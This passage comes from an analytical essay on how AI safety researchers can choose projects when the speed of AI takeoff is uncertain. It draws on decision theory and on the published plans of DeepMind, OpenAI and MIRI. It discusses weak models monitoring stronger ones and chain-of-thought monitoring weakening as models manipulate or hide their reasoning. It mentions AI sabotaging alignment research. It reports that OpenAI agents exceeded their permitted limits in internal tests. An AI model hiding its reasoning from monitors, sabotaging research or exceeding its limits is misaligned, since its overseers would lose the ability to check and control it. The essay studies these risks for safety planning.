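A mixed project may do more good than either. The experiment in which a weak system monitors increasingly strong ones might be worth 0.8 in a continuous takeoff, because it takes longer than a simple test. It might be worth 1 in a jump, because it shows which methods still work across a large gap. At a 20 percent chance of a jump, it is worth 0.84, slightly more than pure testing.

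### What carries over from the study of timelines

The most careful analysis of leverage addresses a related question, whether to plan for AI that arrives soon or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Many people assume the earliest date offers the most leverage, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. According to the note, preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better.

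Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if automation comes in 2035. The note's two authors each roughly estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, and their values were about 29 and 54 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027. The researcher would need to lower the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The authors warn that they might have reached a different ranking on another day, and they consider the general point more important than the numbers.

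Their reasons carry over to takeoff speed unevenly:

- **The amount of other work** carries over directly, since it is the point that Cotton-Barratt and Ord made.
- **The value of the future** carries over in part. The note's main worry about early dates is that a handful of people might end up controlling nearly everything. A jump raises the same worry, because it can put one project far ahead. If a future after a jump is worth less by the same factors of about 1.3 to 1.5, theory's payoff falls from 3 to between 2 and 2.3, and the break-even probability in the first version of the example rises from 23 percent to around 30.
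- **Growth of the field** carries over weakly. The note puts past growth of the effective altruism movement, from which many safety researchers come, at 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. A takeoff that lasts three years longer would allow growth of only 33 to 95 percent, so any hundredfold increase would have to come from outsiders or from AI.
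- **Help from AI** carries over well. In a slow takeoff, researchers might have months or years to use AI workers of about human ability that they can control, and to use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones. A jump would skip much of that period.
- **China's position** mostly doesn't carry over. The authors expect China to have more influence the later AI arrives, but that depends on the date and not on how long takeoff lasts.

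Forethought also expects late arrival and slow takeoff to go together, partly because AI that is harder to improve would take longer both to reach human level and to go beyond it. Byrnes's model is an exception, because he expects a jump, but perhaps not for 5 to 25 years. Someone who plans for that jump could have time to train students and build a new field, which would be a poor plan if a fast takeoff came in 2027.

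### Convenient worlds

Reasoning about leverage can become a way to avoid bad news. A researcher might say, "If there is a jump, we are all dead anyway, so I'll assume there won't be one." The first half is a claim about leverage and, if true, a good reason to work on something else. But it doesn't change the chance of a jump, so the researcher should still support measures that would make one less likely.

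The claim about leverage also needs checking, because people rarely search hard for useful work in a scenario they find hopeless. An estimate of zero leverage may only mean that nobody has looked. In the example, if the chance of a jump is 20 percent, theory needs a payoff of only 3.6 in a jump to match testing, even ignoring crowding.

Each convenient assumption also makes a research plan less likely to fit the world, even if the assumption seems reasonable by itself. Say the researcher assumes continuous takeoff (80 percent likely), a year between new systems (60 percent) and a company that will let outsiders test them (70 percent). If these are independent, there is only a 34 percent chance that all three are true.

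Wentworth is right that work adds little where people would survive anyway, but it also adds little where nothing anyone does will be enough, so always planning for the worst can waste effort. One more researcher does the most good between these extremes, where the outcome is open and few other people are working on what would decide it.

### The researcher's own skills

These payoffs are for an average researcher, but the better choice also depends on a researcher's own strengths. In the first version of the example, an experimentalist who is twice as good as average at testing and half as good at theory should keep testing unless the chance of a jump is above 57 percent. A theorist with the opposite strengths should switch to testing only if that chance is below 5 percent. If both researchers put the chance between 5 and 57 percent, they should choose different work even if they agree completely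 about takeoff.

Forethought similarly gives different advice to researchers and funders about when to expect AI. It advises people who know the field well and can start at once to favor early dates, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon. It advises funders to give more weight to 2035, since new organizations need time before they can spend large sums well. The same probably holds for takeoff speed. A funder can pay for far more useful work during a slow takeoff than a fast one, while a researcher who already has a good idea for handling a fast takeoff can work on it today.

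Researchers can learn new skills, but this takes time. If the experimentalist could become an average theorist by studying for two of the next five years, theory's payoffs over those five years would fall by two-fifths, to 0.06 and 1.8. Retraining would then be worthwhile for someone of average ability at testing only if the chance of a jump were above 34 percent. This experimentalist is twice as good at testing, so the chance would have to be above 52 percent.

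## How can one choose when no probability can be trusted?

Every comparison between testing and theory so far has required a probability of a jump. With the original payoffs, the break-even probability was 23 percent. But nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs, so a researcher may reasonably distrust any estimate precise enough to settle the choice.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the right models of how the future will unfold, the probabilities to use in those models, or the value of the possible outcomes. A roulette player faces ordinary uncertainty, because everyone agrees how the wheel works and what the odds are.

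Takeoff fits every part of the definition. Some people model it with an economic feedback equation and others with theories of the brain. Sarma and colleagues describe another view, that bottlenecks leave a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI far more capable than people. There is no past takeoff to test these models against. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and past forecasts that failed. People also disagree about values. For example, two Forethought writers differ on how valuable a later arrival of AI would be.

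*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that deep uncertainty also arises because people make decisions over time that change the system. For example, if safety researchers persuade companies to pause partway through a takeoff, the takeoff will last longer.

The uncertainty is deepest for the period after AI starts doing most AI research. Ordinary probabilities may be good enough for a project that will finish within a model generation or two.

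### Looking for plans that rarely fail

Robust decision making looks for plans that do acceptably well in many possible futures, without predicting which one will come. In the version that Lempert and colleagues propose, analysts work roughly as follows:

1. They list the available plans, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways these might interact, and the measures of success.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, as varied as existing knowledge allows.
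3. The analysts choose a promising plan and search for scenarios in which it does much worse than the alternatives.
4. They change the plan to prevent those failures and search again.
5. They decide whether they can accept the failures that remain.

This method produces a plan and a description of the conditions under which it fails. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development over the 21st century and found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust.

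We can apply a simple version of this to the research projects in the earlier example. Suppose a project is acceptable if, in every scenario, it is worth at least half as much as the best project. Testing fails this standard because it is worth nothing in a jump. Theory fails because it is worth only 0.1 in a continuous takeoff, where testing is worth 1. The experiment in which weak systems monitor stronger ones is worth 0.8 in a continuous takeoff and 1 in a jump, so it is acceptable unless theory would be worth more than 2 in a jump.

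The researcher can then ask whether theory written today would apply well enough to an unfamiliar system to be worth more than 2, instead of estimating the chance of a jump. The standard of one-half is arbitrary, though. If the researcher requires two-thirds of the best result, monitoring falls short once theory is worth more than 1.5.

An acceptable result may also be the wrong goal. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that people dissatisfied with the status quo may care most about the few scenarios that offer huge gains. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe could reasonably prefer a long shot to a project that does fairly well in every scenario.

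### Keeping regret small

Another approach is to limit how much a plan could cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. The regret of plan *j* in scenario *f* is

Regret(*j*, *f*) = (value of the best plan in *f*) − (value of *j* in *f*)

The minimax regret rule, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Using the payoffs from the comparison of testing and theory, the regrets are:

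| | Continuous takeoff | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on current systems | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Theory meant to work first time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A researcher who has to choose one should choose theory, but dividing the effort reduces the largest regret further. If a share *s* goes to testing, the regret is 0.9(1 − *s*) in a continuous takeoff and 3*s* in a jump. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *s* = 0.9/3.9, or 23 percent, where the regret is 0.69.

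This calculation uses no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the payoff of 3, which nobody has measured. If theory is worth only 0.5 in a jump, the regrets are equal when 0.9(1 − *s*) = 0.5*s*, and the share for testing rises to 64 percent, so the plan changes from mostly theory to mostly testing.

The 23 percent figure matches the break-even probability of a jump because both come from the same equation. Minimax regret needs only the payoffs, whereas expected value also needs a probability. This is an advantage only if the payoffs can be trusted, and here the value of theory if a jump happens is at least as uncertain as the probability of a jump.

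The answer also depends on which rule the researcher uses. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best result available in the scenario, because missing out on $100 matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. A more cautious person might ignore regret and maximize the result in the worst scenario. The table shows the share of effort that each rule gives to testing:

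| Rule | Theory is worth 3 in a jump | Theory is worth 0.5 in a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case regret | 23 percent | 64 percent |
| Smallest worst-case regret, as a share of the best result | 47 percent | 47 percent |
| Largest worst-case result | 74 percent | 29 percent |

Relative regret gives an answer that doesn't depend on the disputed payoff, but it does so by treating losing half of a payoff of 3 as no worse than losing half of a payoff of 0.5. If useful work would do six times as much good, a researcher should want the plan to reflect that.

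Minimax regret can also give too much influence to far-fetched scenarios. Suppose that in one imagined scenario, an eccentric project is worth 1,000 and everything else is worth nothing. Even if the project is worthless in the other scenarios, the rule puts more than 99 percent of effort into it, however unlikely the imagined scenario is. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that members of a group can manipulate the rule by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

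Yet they also advise analysts to include doubtful scenarios at first, because leaving out an important one is the more dangerous mistake. Analysts can later examine any scenario that drives the result and remove it if it is implausible. This is sensible, but judging a scenario implausible requires a rough estimate of its probability.

### Do choices imply probabilities anyway?

Savage, who proposed the regret rule, also made the best-known argument that planners can't avoid using probabilities. He proved that people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions act as if they gave each scenario a probability and chose the plan with the highest expected value. A researcher who claims to have no idea whether there will be a jump, but spends the whole year on testing, acts like someone who puts the chance at 23 percent or less. Leaving that estimate unstated only makes it harder for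 colleagues to criticize.

This Bayesian reply is especially awkward for minimax regret. With the original payoffs, a split of 23 percent testing and 77 percent theory maximizes expected value only if the chance of a jump is exactly 23 percent. At any other probability, putting everything into one project has a higher expected value. If new evidence lowered the estimated chance of a jump from 30 percent to 5, a researcher maximizing expected value would switch from theory to testing, but one using minimax regret would keep the same split.

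Savage's proof doesn't show where a probability should come from or that it will be reliable. Someone forced to bet will reveal a number, just as someone forced to guess the population of an unfamiliar town will name one. Some statisticians and philosophers therefore allow a person to have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A researcher might say that the chance of a jump is between 10 and 40 percent and that the evidence supports nothing more precise.

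A range doesn't always single out one project. The break-even point of 23 percent lies inside this range, so testing is better at one end and theory at the other. The researcher can still compare the projects at both ends:

| | Value if a jump is 10 percent likely | Value if a jump is 40 percent likely | Largest shortfall from the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Theory | 0.39 | 1.26 | 0.51 |
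| Monitoring experiment | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Monitoring has the smallest possible shortfall and the highest value at the less favorable end of its range. With no limits on the probability, theory would have been the minimax-regret choice over monitoring, because monitoring's regret in a jump is 2. Even a rough range can therefore change the decision.

The obvious objection is that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, monitoring has the smallest shortfall until the upper end of the range passes about 45 percent, so it doesn't matter whether that end is 35 or 40 percent. But ranges can be too cautious. Someone who insists that the chance could be anything between 0 and 100 percent usually cannot narrow the range, whatever evidence arrives.

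### Plans with a sell-by date

A researcher can revise the choice later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to plan for change, illustrated with Dutch water management. Planners define success and work out how long each possible action would meet that definition in different futures. An action's tipping point is the point at which it stops being good enough, and its sell-by date is when that happens.

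Next, the planners draw a map of routes from one action to another, like a subway map. They choose a few preferred routes and decide what they must do now to keep those routes open. They also choose signposts, the facts they will monitor, and triggers, the values at which they will take the next action.

Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing plan for the area around the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, would work for about 30 years and that improvements could add about 10 more. They also found that some choices rule out others. If the Dutch protect the area from floods by installing huge pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, they can't raise that level to store more fresh water.

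A research group can make a similar mistake by hiring only experimentalists and building all its equipment around language models, because it may then be unable to change direction if its premise fails. Keeping one theorist on staff costs money every year but preserves the option to change. How long a safety method stays useful would depend on the gap between systems rather than on the method's age. For example, a monitor that works on systems up to three generations ahead of it is no longer adequate once developers are likely to move four generations ahead before anyone can replace it.

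Sea levels rise over decades, which gives Dutch engineers time to respond. An AI researcher may have much less. If learning to do theory takes two years, a trigger that comes one year before takeoff is too late. A sudden jump may give no warning. Adaptive plans therefore suit a takeoff that speeds up visibly better than they suit a jump, and anyone who wants protection against a jump has to do some of the work beforehand.

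Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two methods they combined gives no clear guidance on when to take precautions immediately and when to wait for a trigger. For takeoff, a reasonable test is whether the warning would leave enough time to respond. Retraining fails this test in the example above, while moving money between existing research groups might pass it.

Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review applies some of these ideas to AGI. It recommends that governments, laboratories and funders prepare for a range of futures instead of planning around one forecast. It identifies measures that would be useful in any of these futures, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and ways to track their progress. It distinguishes these from measures that make sense only if AGI comes soon or only if it comes late, such as aggressive safety requirements in the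 near term.

The review's judgments here are qualitative, so they don't show how much worse a measure would have to perform to no longer count as robust. The review also says that many of its proposed preparations might not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years, so evaluation capacity would not be robust to a takeoff that starts in two years if it takes five to build.

The review recommends agreeing in advance on triggers, meaning developments that should make people reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against tying automatic responses to them. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could have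 fully foreseen. A research group can more safely commit to reassessing its premise when a trigger occurs, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep it.

The review also cites 2025 RAND work in which Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury proposed classifying possible AGI futures by features such as takeoff speed and how centralized AI ownership is. Such a classification could supply the varied scenarios that robust decision making needs, but someone would still have to estimate how well each research project would do in them.

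### One premise for a person, several for a field

Dividing effort between premises is easier for a field than for one person. A researcher who followed the first regret calculation would spend 12 weeks of the year on testing and 40 on theory, and might finish nothing in those 12 weeks. A field of 100 people could have 23 full-time testers and 77 full-time theorists. Each person could become expert in one kind of work and design experiments around a single premise.

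Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) explains why a field should want some people to work on less promising ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks the science was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time favored their opponents. He says the same of the last chemists who defended phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, although they turned out to be wrong.

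Kitcher gives a mathematical example in which *N* chemists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that the methods can't both succeed. The first method should then get

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

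people, and the second should get the rest. If the formula gives more than *N*, everyone should use the first method.

The same formula can describe a field preparing for two kinds of takeoff, since only one will happen. Suppose continuous takeoff is 80 percent likely and unlimited staff preparing for it would have a 75 percent chance of success, so *p*₁ is 0.6. Suppose a jump is 20 percent likely and unlimited staff would have a 50 percent chance, so *p*₂ is 0.1. If *k* is 0.05, the first 14 people working on either premise achieve about half of what unlimited staff could.

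With 100 researchers, 68 should then assume continuous takeoff and 32 should assume a jump, even though assuming a jump is only a sixth as promising. This split gives the field a 66 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone assumes continuous takeoff. The gain comes from diminishing returns, because the last 32 people would add very little to the work on continuous takeoff.

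The size of the field matters too. If it has fewer than 36 researchers, all of them should work on continuous takeoff. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people join. With such methods, a field large enough to staff both fully should still divide, but if the whole field can't fully staff either, everyone should use the better one.

These figures are only illustrative and depend on probabilities, but the broader point depends less on them. If all 100 researchers ask which takeoff is more likely, they will reach the same answer and choose the same premise. They will tend towards the better division, without anyone in charge, if each instead asks where one more person would help most given what the others are doing. To answer that, they need to know roughly how many people already work from each premise.

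Researchers may also drop a premise too early because they all see the same discouraging result. Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study scientists who learn from one another's experiments. In some settings, the group was more likely to reach the right answer when its members knew less about each other's results. If everyone hears about an unlucky early experiment, they may all abandon the better method, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. But groups that shared less took longer to reach a correct conclusion.

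*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers as its historical example. Most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and it took about three decades to recover. Zollman found that scientists keep pursuing different approaches for longer if they share less information or start with extreme beliefs. If both conditions hold at once, the disagreement never ends. Diversity therefore helps when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends as scientists accept the evidence.

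*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the advantage of sharing less depends on the simulation's settings. These models are therefore not a good reason for safety researchers to hide results from each other. The case for temporarily keeping a variety of approaches is stronger because it holds across many different models.

Some takeoff researchers already have extreme starting beliefs. Byrnes has developed his brain-based model while most of the field works on language models, and his persistence is useful to colleagues who think he is probably wrong. It would be less useful if they stopped reading each other's work. A funder who supports both sides could ask each to publish its results, including the failures, and to state beforehand what evidence would make it give up its premise.

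## How have research groups used a takeoff premise, and when should they drop it?

Few groups have published the premise they plan by, let alone the evidence that would make them drop it. Google DeepMind has come closest with *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which made continuous progress part of the company's safety plan about six years after Shah's comment on LessWrong. The paper lists five assumptions: developers will keep using today's broad approach to AI, AI won't stop improving at human level, very capable AI could arrive soon or much later, automated research might speed up progress, and progress will be "approximately continuous."

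### DeepMind's approximate continuity

Approximate continuity means that AI's general abilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues base this premise on much the same evidence as the earlier case for smooth progress. They don't claim that progress will be smooth over calendar time, and they see a significant chance of a large jump if AI becomes an expert AI researcher and progress speeds up, because research effort would then rise so quickly.

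The assumption allows for some surprises, if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. The paper treats unreliable skills as less worrying because the worst dangers involve complex plans. For example, an AI that succeeds at each step of a ten-step plan 60 percent of the time will complete all ten only about 0.6 percent of the time. Surprises are too frequent if developers can't deal with each one. A surprise is too general if a model suddenly improves at everything. A model that improves at only one skill will probably still be limited by its others.

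The tolerances for size and generality may be too generous. Companies run many copies of a model at once. If 100 copies each tried the ten-step plan and succeeded or failed independently, there would be about a 45 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The failures might alert people, but only if they were monitoring the copies. A narrow improvement could also give a model the one skill it still needed to do something dangerous.

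According to a footnote, a drastic enough acceleration in ability relative to inputs counts as a jump. Suppose each doubling of inputs has added 5 points to a broad test score. If the next doubling adds 40 points, the assumption has failed, even if the score passed through every value in between. If developers instead double inputs eight times in a month and gain the same 40 points, the assumption still holds.

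This premise lets DeepMind prepare for a limited range of systems. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. Their plan covers AI that does research much as people do, but not superintelligence or AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They expect to see these risks coming in time to develop safeguards, if safety research speeds up too.

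At least one of the risks they postponed may need attention already. An AI that learns a great deal while working on a task might come to understand the world differently, and its goals might change as a result. The researchers set this risk aside partly because AI was much worse than people at learning new things on the spot. They named the ARC-AGI tests as a measure of that skill and said it was important to keep monitoring it. On the newest of those tests, the best models went from failing to mostly succeeding within six months. That weakens the original reason for waiting, although a high score on small games doesn't show that an AI's goals will drift.

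### Can people iterate every three days?

In episode 45 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised an objection with Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the paper. The objection was that people still need time to learn from each experiment, however fast AI improves.

Albanie answered that developers would keep measuring AI's research ability and estimating how much further it could rise before their safeguards stopped working, and would do this more often as progress sped up. Filan imagined a new checkpoint every three days, which DeepMind's staff might manage, and then one every day and a half, which they couldn't. He asked whether AI would have to do much of the safety work by then. Albanie agreed that this was "a fairly foundational component" of the plan if progress was fast. If developers couldn't be confident enough in the arrangement, they would have to stop.

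Besides continuity, the plan therefore requires AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up everything else. Shah and colleagues expect this in the near future, because safety research and other AI research both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets, but they find the longer term hard to predict. The company also has to be willing to stop. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less cautious rival races ahead.

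Writing down the assumptions changed at least one researcher's priorities. Albanie told Filan that he had examined the arguments for a feedback loop in detail and now spent more of his time on the fastest scenarios. He was learning how to protect model weights from theft and thinking about tools to help people make good decisions when they have little time.

### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI has held both premises. It wrote on a 2025 web page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

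This change reversed OpenAI's reasoning about when to release a model. If AGI will arrive suddenly, developers can only practice for it by treating current systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, releasing the current system helps developers learn how to make the next one safer. OpenAI added that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for systems trained in other ways, and that it might limit riskier models to trusted users.

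MIRI published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a critique whose author was not writing for the whole institute. OpenAI had predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and that AGI would start to transform the world within a few years. The author objected that "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer" if people can predict that events will be unmanageable. OpenAI seemed to be using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, which didn't fit its own forecast.

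The reply slightly overstates that forecast, because OpenAI said the changes would begin, not finish, within a few years. But the objection is sound. OpenAI's policy requires weaker systems to come first and people to have enough time to learn from them, and evidence of continuous progress supports only the first requirement. DeepMind at least makes this distinction explicit, although it still needs enough time to learn from weaker systems.

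The reply also questioned whether companies should learn by building more powerful systems at all. It argued that if an experiment might kill everyone, uncertainty about the result is a reason to wait, and the company should have to show that the experiment is safe.

### Has OpenAI changed its premise again?

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a more worrying situation in *An Alien Mind*. He expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and AI to do more and more of its own development. He is describing progress over several years, so this isn't a prediction of a discontinuous takeoff. He also thinks AI becomes more intelligent over such periods as developers use more computing power, which is close to DeepMind's assumption.

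Other parts of the essay make continuity less useful to safety researchers. Pachocki writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He also thinks AI can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, if it surpasses them at enough things. This is a reason to worry about narrow improvements that DeepMind's assumption allows.

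OpenAI checks for hidden misbehavior mainly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. This method is also becoming less reliable. Pachocki's reasons are that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. The next model might therefore be only moderately more capable than the last but much harder to check. DeepMind's continuity assumption doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what AI can do, not how well people can monitor it.

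OpenAI has also slowed down. In the summer of 2026, after some of its AI agents went beyond their permitted limits during internal testing, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

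These decisions change OpenAI's pace but not its premise. The company found problems in existing systems and paused to deal with them, as someone who expects continuous progress should. Pachocki also wants developers to build a series of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for increasingly capable AI. But he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer," and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

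The pauses weaken OpenAI's case for learning from deployment. The agents that broke their limits were running inside the company, so problems like this can arise before a model is released. If a model is too risky to release, nobody can learn from how the public uses it. OpenAI can still learn from each system before it builds the next, but more of that learning now has to come from internal tests, while its main monitoring method is getting weaker.

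### What MIRI does differently

MIRI used to be the most prominent group preparing for a sudden takeoff, mainly through technical research. In 2024, it announced that it was putting policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

MIRI's recent work follows that plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous AI advances but keep using current, safe applications. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), lists six more papers by its governance team and introduces a channel for AI news and analysis. By autumn, MIRI was citing calls for a slowdown from AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees as a sign that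 a global conversation had begun.

Neither this plan nor the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires a sudden takeoff. On the book's website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes a very rapid takeoff as "decently likely" but treats it mainly as a reason to act sooner. If bacteria double every hour, a colony may take a day or two to become visible and only a few more hours to cover the dish. Nobody knows how close AI is to a similar point, so MIRI wants governments to act before the danger is obvious.

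The website supports this with Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans. It also notes that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right. That is like going from a chimpanzee's brain size to a human's five times in a row, yet general ability rose fairly smoothly. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't produce a sudden leap, though it can't rule out a threshold at larger sizes.

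DeepMind and MIRI therefore disagree about more than takeoff speed. DeepMind expects to find and fix problems as AI improves, but MIRI expects that approach to fail eventually however fast takeoff is, so evidence of smooth progress alone wouldn't change MIRI's plan much.

### Which research depends most on continuity?

Some kinds of safety work lose much more than others if the premise is wrong:

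| Kind of work | If progress is continuous but very fast | If there is a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on current models | Useful if results arrive before the next system | Results may not apply to the new system |
| Using AI for alignment research | Badly needed, because people are too slow | AI may become dangerous before it can help |
| Theory meant to work first time | May not be ready | Useful if it applies to the new system |
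| Agreements to slow down | Can create time, if countries agree early | May prevent the jump, if they cover its cause |

DeepMind's plan relies mainly on methods that developers can add to current AI training at short notice. Shah and colleagues chose these because powerful AI might arrive by 2030. They also think companies should invest in research that takes longer but could provide more safety, such as agent foundations and formal methods. Agent foundations studies the general nature of goal-directed systems, and formal methods use mathematics to prove facts about software. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would do less harm to this theoretical work than to testing, but the work might not be finished in time if takeoff comes early, even if it is smooth.

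Using AI for alignment research depends most on continuity. Suppose AI can do useful alignment research once its ability reaches 60 points on some scale, and can cause a catastrophe at 80. If each new system gains 5 points, developers get four systems that can help before any is that dangerous, at 60, 65, 70 and 75. If ability jumps from 55 to 80 between one system and the next, they get none. And if AI becomes that dangerous before it can do useful alignment research, small steps don't help. MIRI's reply pointed out that nobody knows where these two thresholds are or how far apart they are.

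The AIs doing the research also have to be trustworthy. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defense, one that tries to give an AI the right goals and another that tries to prevent severe harm if the first fails. Only the first gives developers an AI that will do its best to align its successor. The second may stop an AI from causing a disaster, but stopping it from sabotaging research that people can't easily check would be harder.

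Albanie said that if progress accelerates, DeepMind's varied plan will increasingly become a plan to automate safety research. This is a problem because the plan would then depend most on continuity at a time when the evidence for continuity is weakest.

Even agreements to slow down AI development rely on a premise about takeoff, because they depend on what dangerous AI requires. If it needs huge data centers, governments can monitor those, but such monitoring would miss the kind of brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Agreements also take time to negotiate, so they can't be a response to a takeoff that has already begun and will last only months.

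### A gain far outside the forecast

Shah and colleagues say they would need to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a different paradigm replaced today's, but they don't say how large a surprise would make them abandon the assumption of continuity. The strongest evidence against continuity would be a gain in general ability far larger than developers had forecast and that their increase in inputs couldn't explain.

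Ordinary forecasts of test scores can miss by many points, as Owen's did, so a research group could set a high bar for dropping its premise, such as two years' progress at once on most tests. At recent rates, that would be about 30 points on Epoch's index. One year's progress at once, or about 15 points, could be enough for the group to review its plans.

The developer would see such a gain first, during training or in the tests that follow. Outsiders might not see it until the developer released the model, possibly months later, and might never see it if the developer used the model only internally.

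Even then, outsiders would have trouble checking DeepMind's assumption. They can see how quickly scores rise over time, but they usually don't know how much computing power or research effort a company used. A 30-point gain might be a jump or the normal result of an enormous increase in inputs.

Automated research makes this harder, because it isn't clear how to count the effort of a million AI researchers. If developers judge the amount of effort by how much AI improved, they can explain away any jump. To avoid this, they need to choose a measure beforehand, such as the number of chip-hours used to run AI researchers, and forecast how much improvement a given amount will produce.

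### A training method that leaves old trends behind

A new way of training AI could also give research groups a reason to drop the premise. Shah and colleagues expect such a method to follow its own trend as inputs increase. They think the method is unlikely to start far above the existing trend, but they don't rule that out.

Company insiders can know about a new method long before anyone else. Pachocki recalls that an internal OpenAI project produced the first convincing results for reasoning models in mid-2023, but OpenAI didn't release a reasoning model until more than a year later. Meanwhile, outside researchers were planning experiments around models that insiders already expected to surpass. AI progress sped up but remained fairly smooth in that case, though a similar delay could hide a jump from outside researchers in the future.

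A safety researcher should care about a new training method even if test scores stay on trend. For instance, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may fail on a model that reasons without writing. The researcher could train two small models of similar ability, one with the old method and one with the new, and see whether a monitor that works on the first also works on the second. If it doesn't, the researcher should stop assuming that earlier results carry over.

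Some new methods may appear outside the large companies. Shah and colleagues worry about techniques that greatly improve a publicly available model without access to its inner workings. People would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. The inventor would know first, and the company might find out only after the technique had spread.

### Research that outruns safety testing

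Progress can also remain continuous but become too fast for the premise to be useful. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a system for safety and builds a new one every four weeks. Even if it hires more people to test several systems at once, each set of results arrives two weeks after the next system. DeepMind's assumption would still be true, but researchers would no longer learn from one system before facing the next.

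AI companies are best placed to see this coming, and the signs are currently mixed. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But people still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours.

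That second figure could change the pace of research quite suddenly. If half of all tasks need help, and the tasks are independent, AI will complete five in a row unaided only about 3 percent of the time. If only a tenth need help, the chance rises to 59 percent. Fairly ordinary improvements in AI could therefore take a company from supervising nearly every project to leaving most of them alone.

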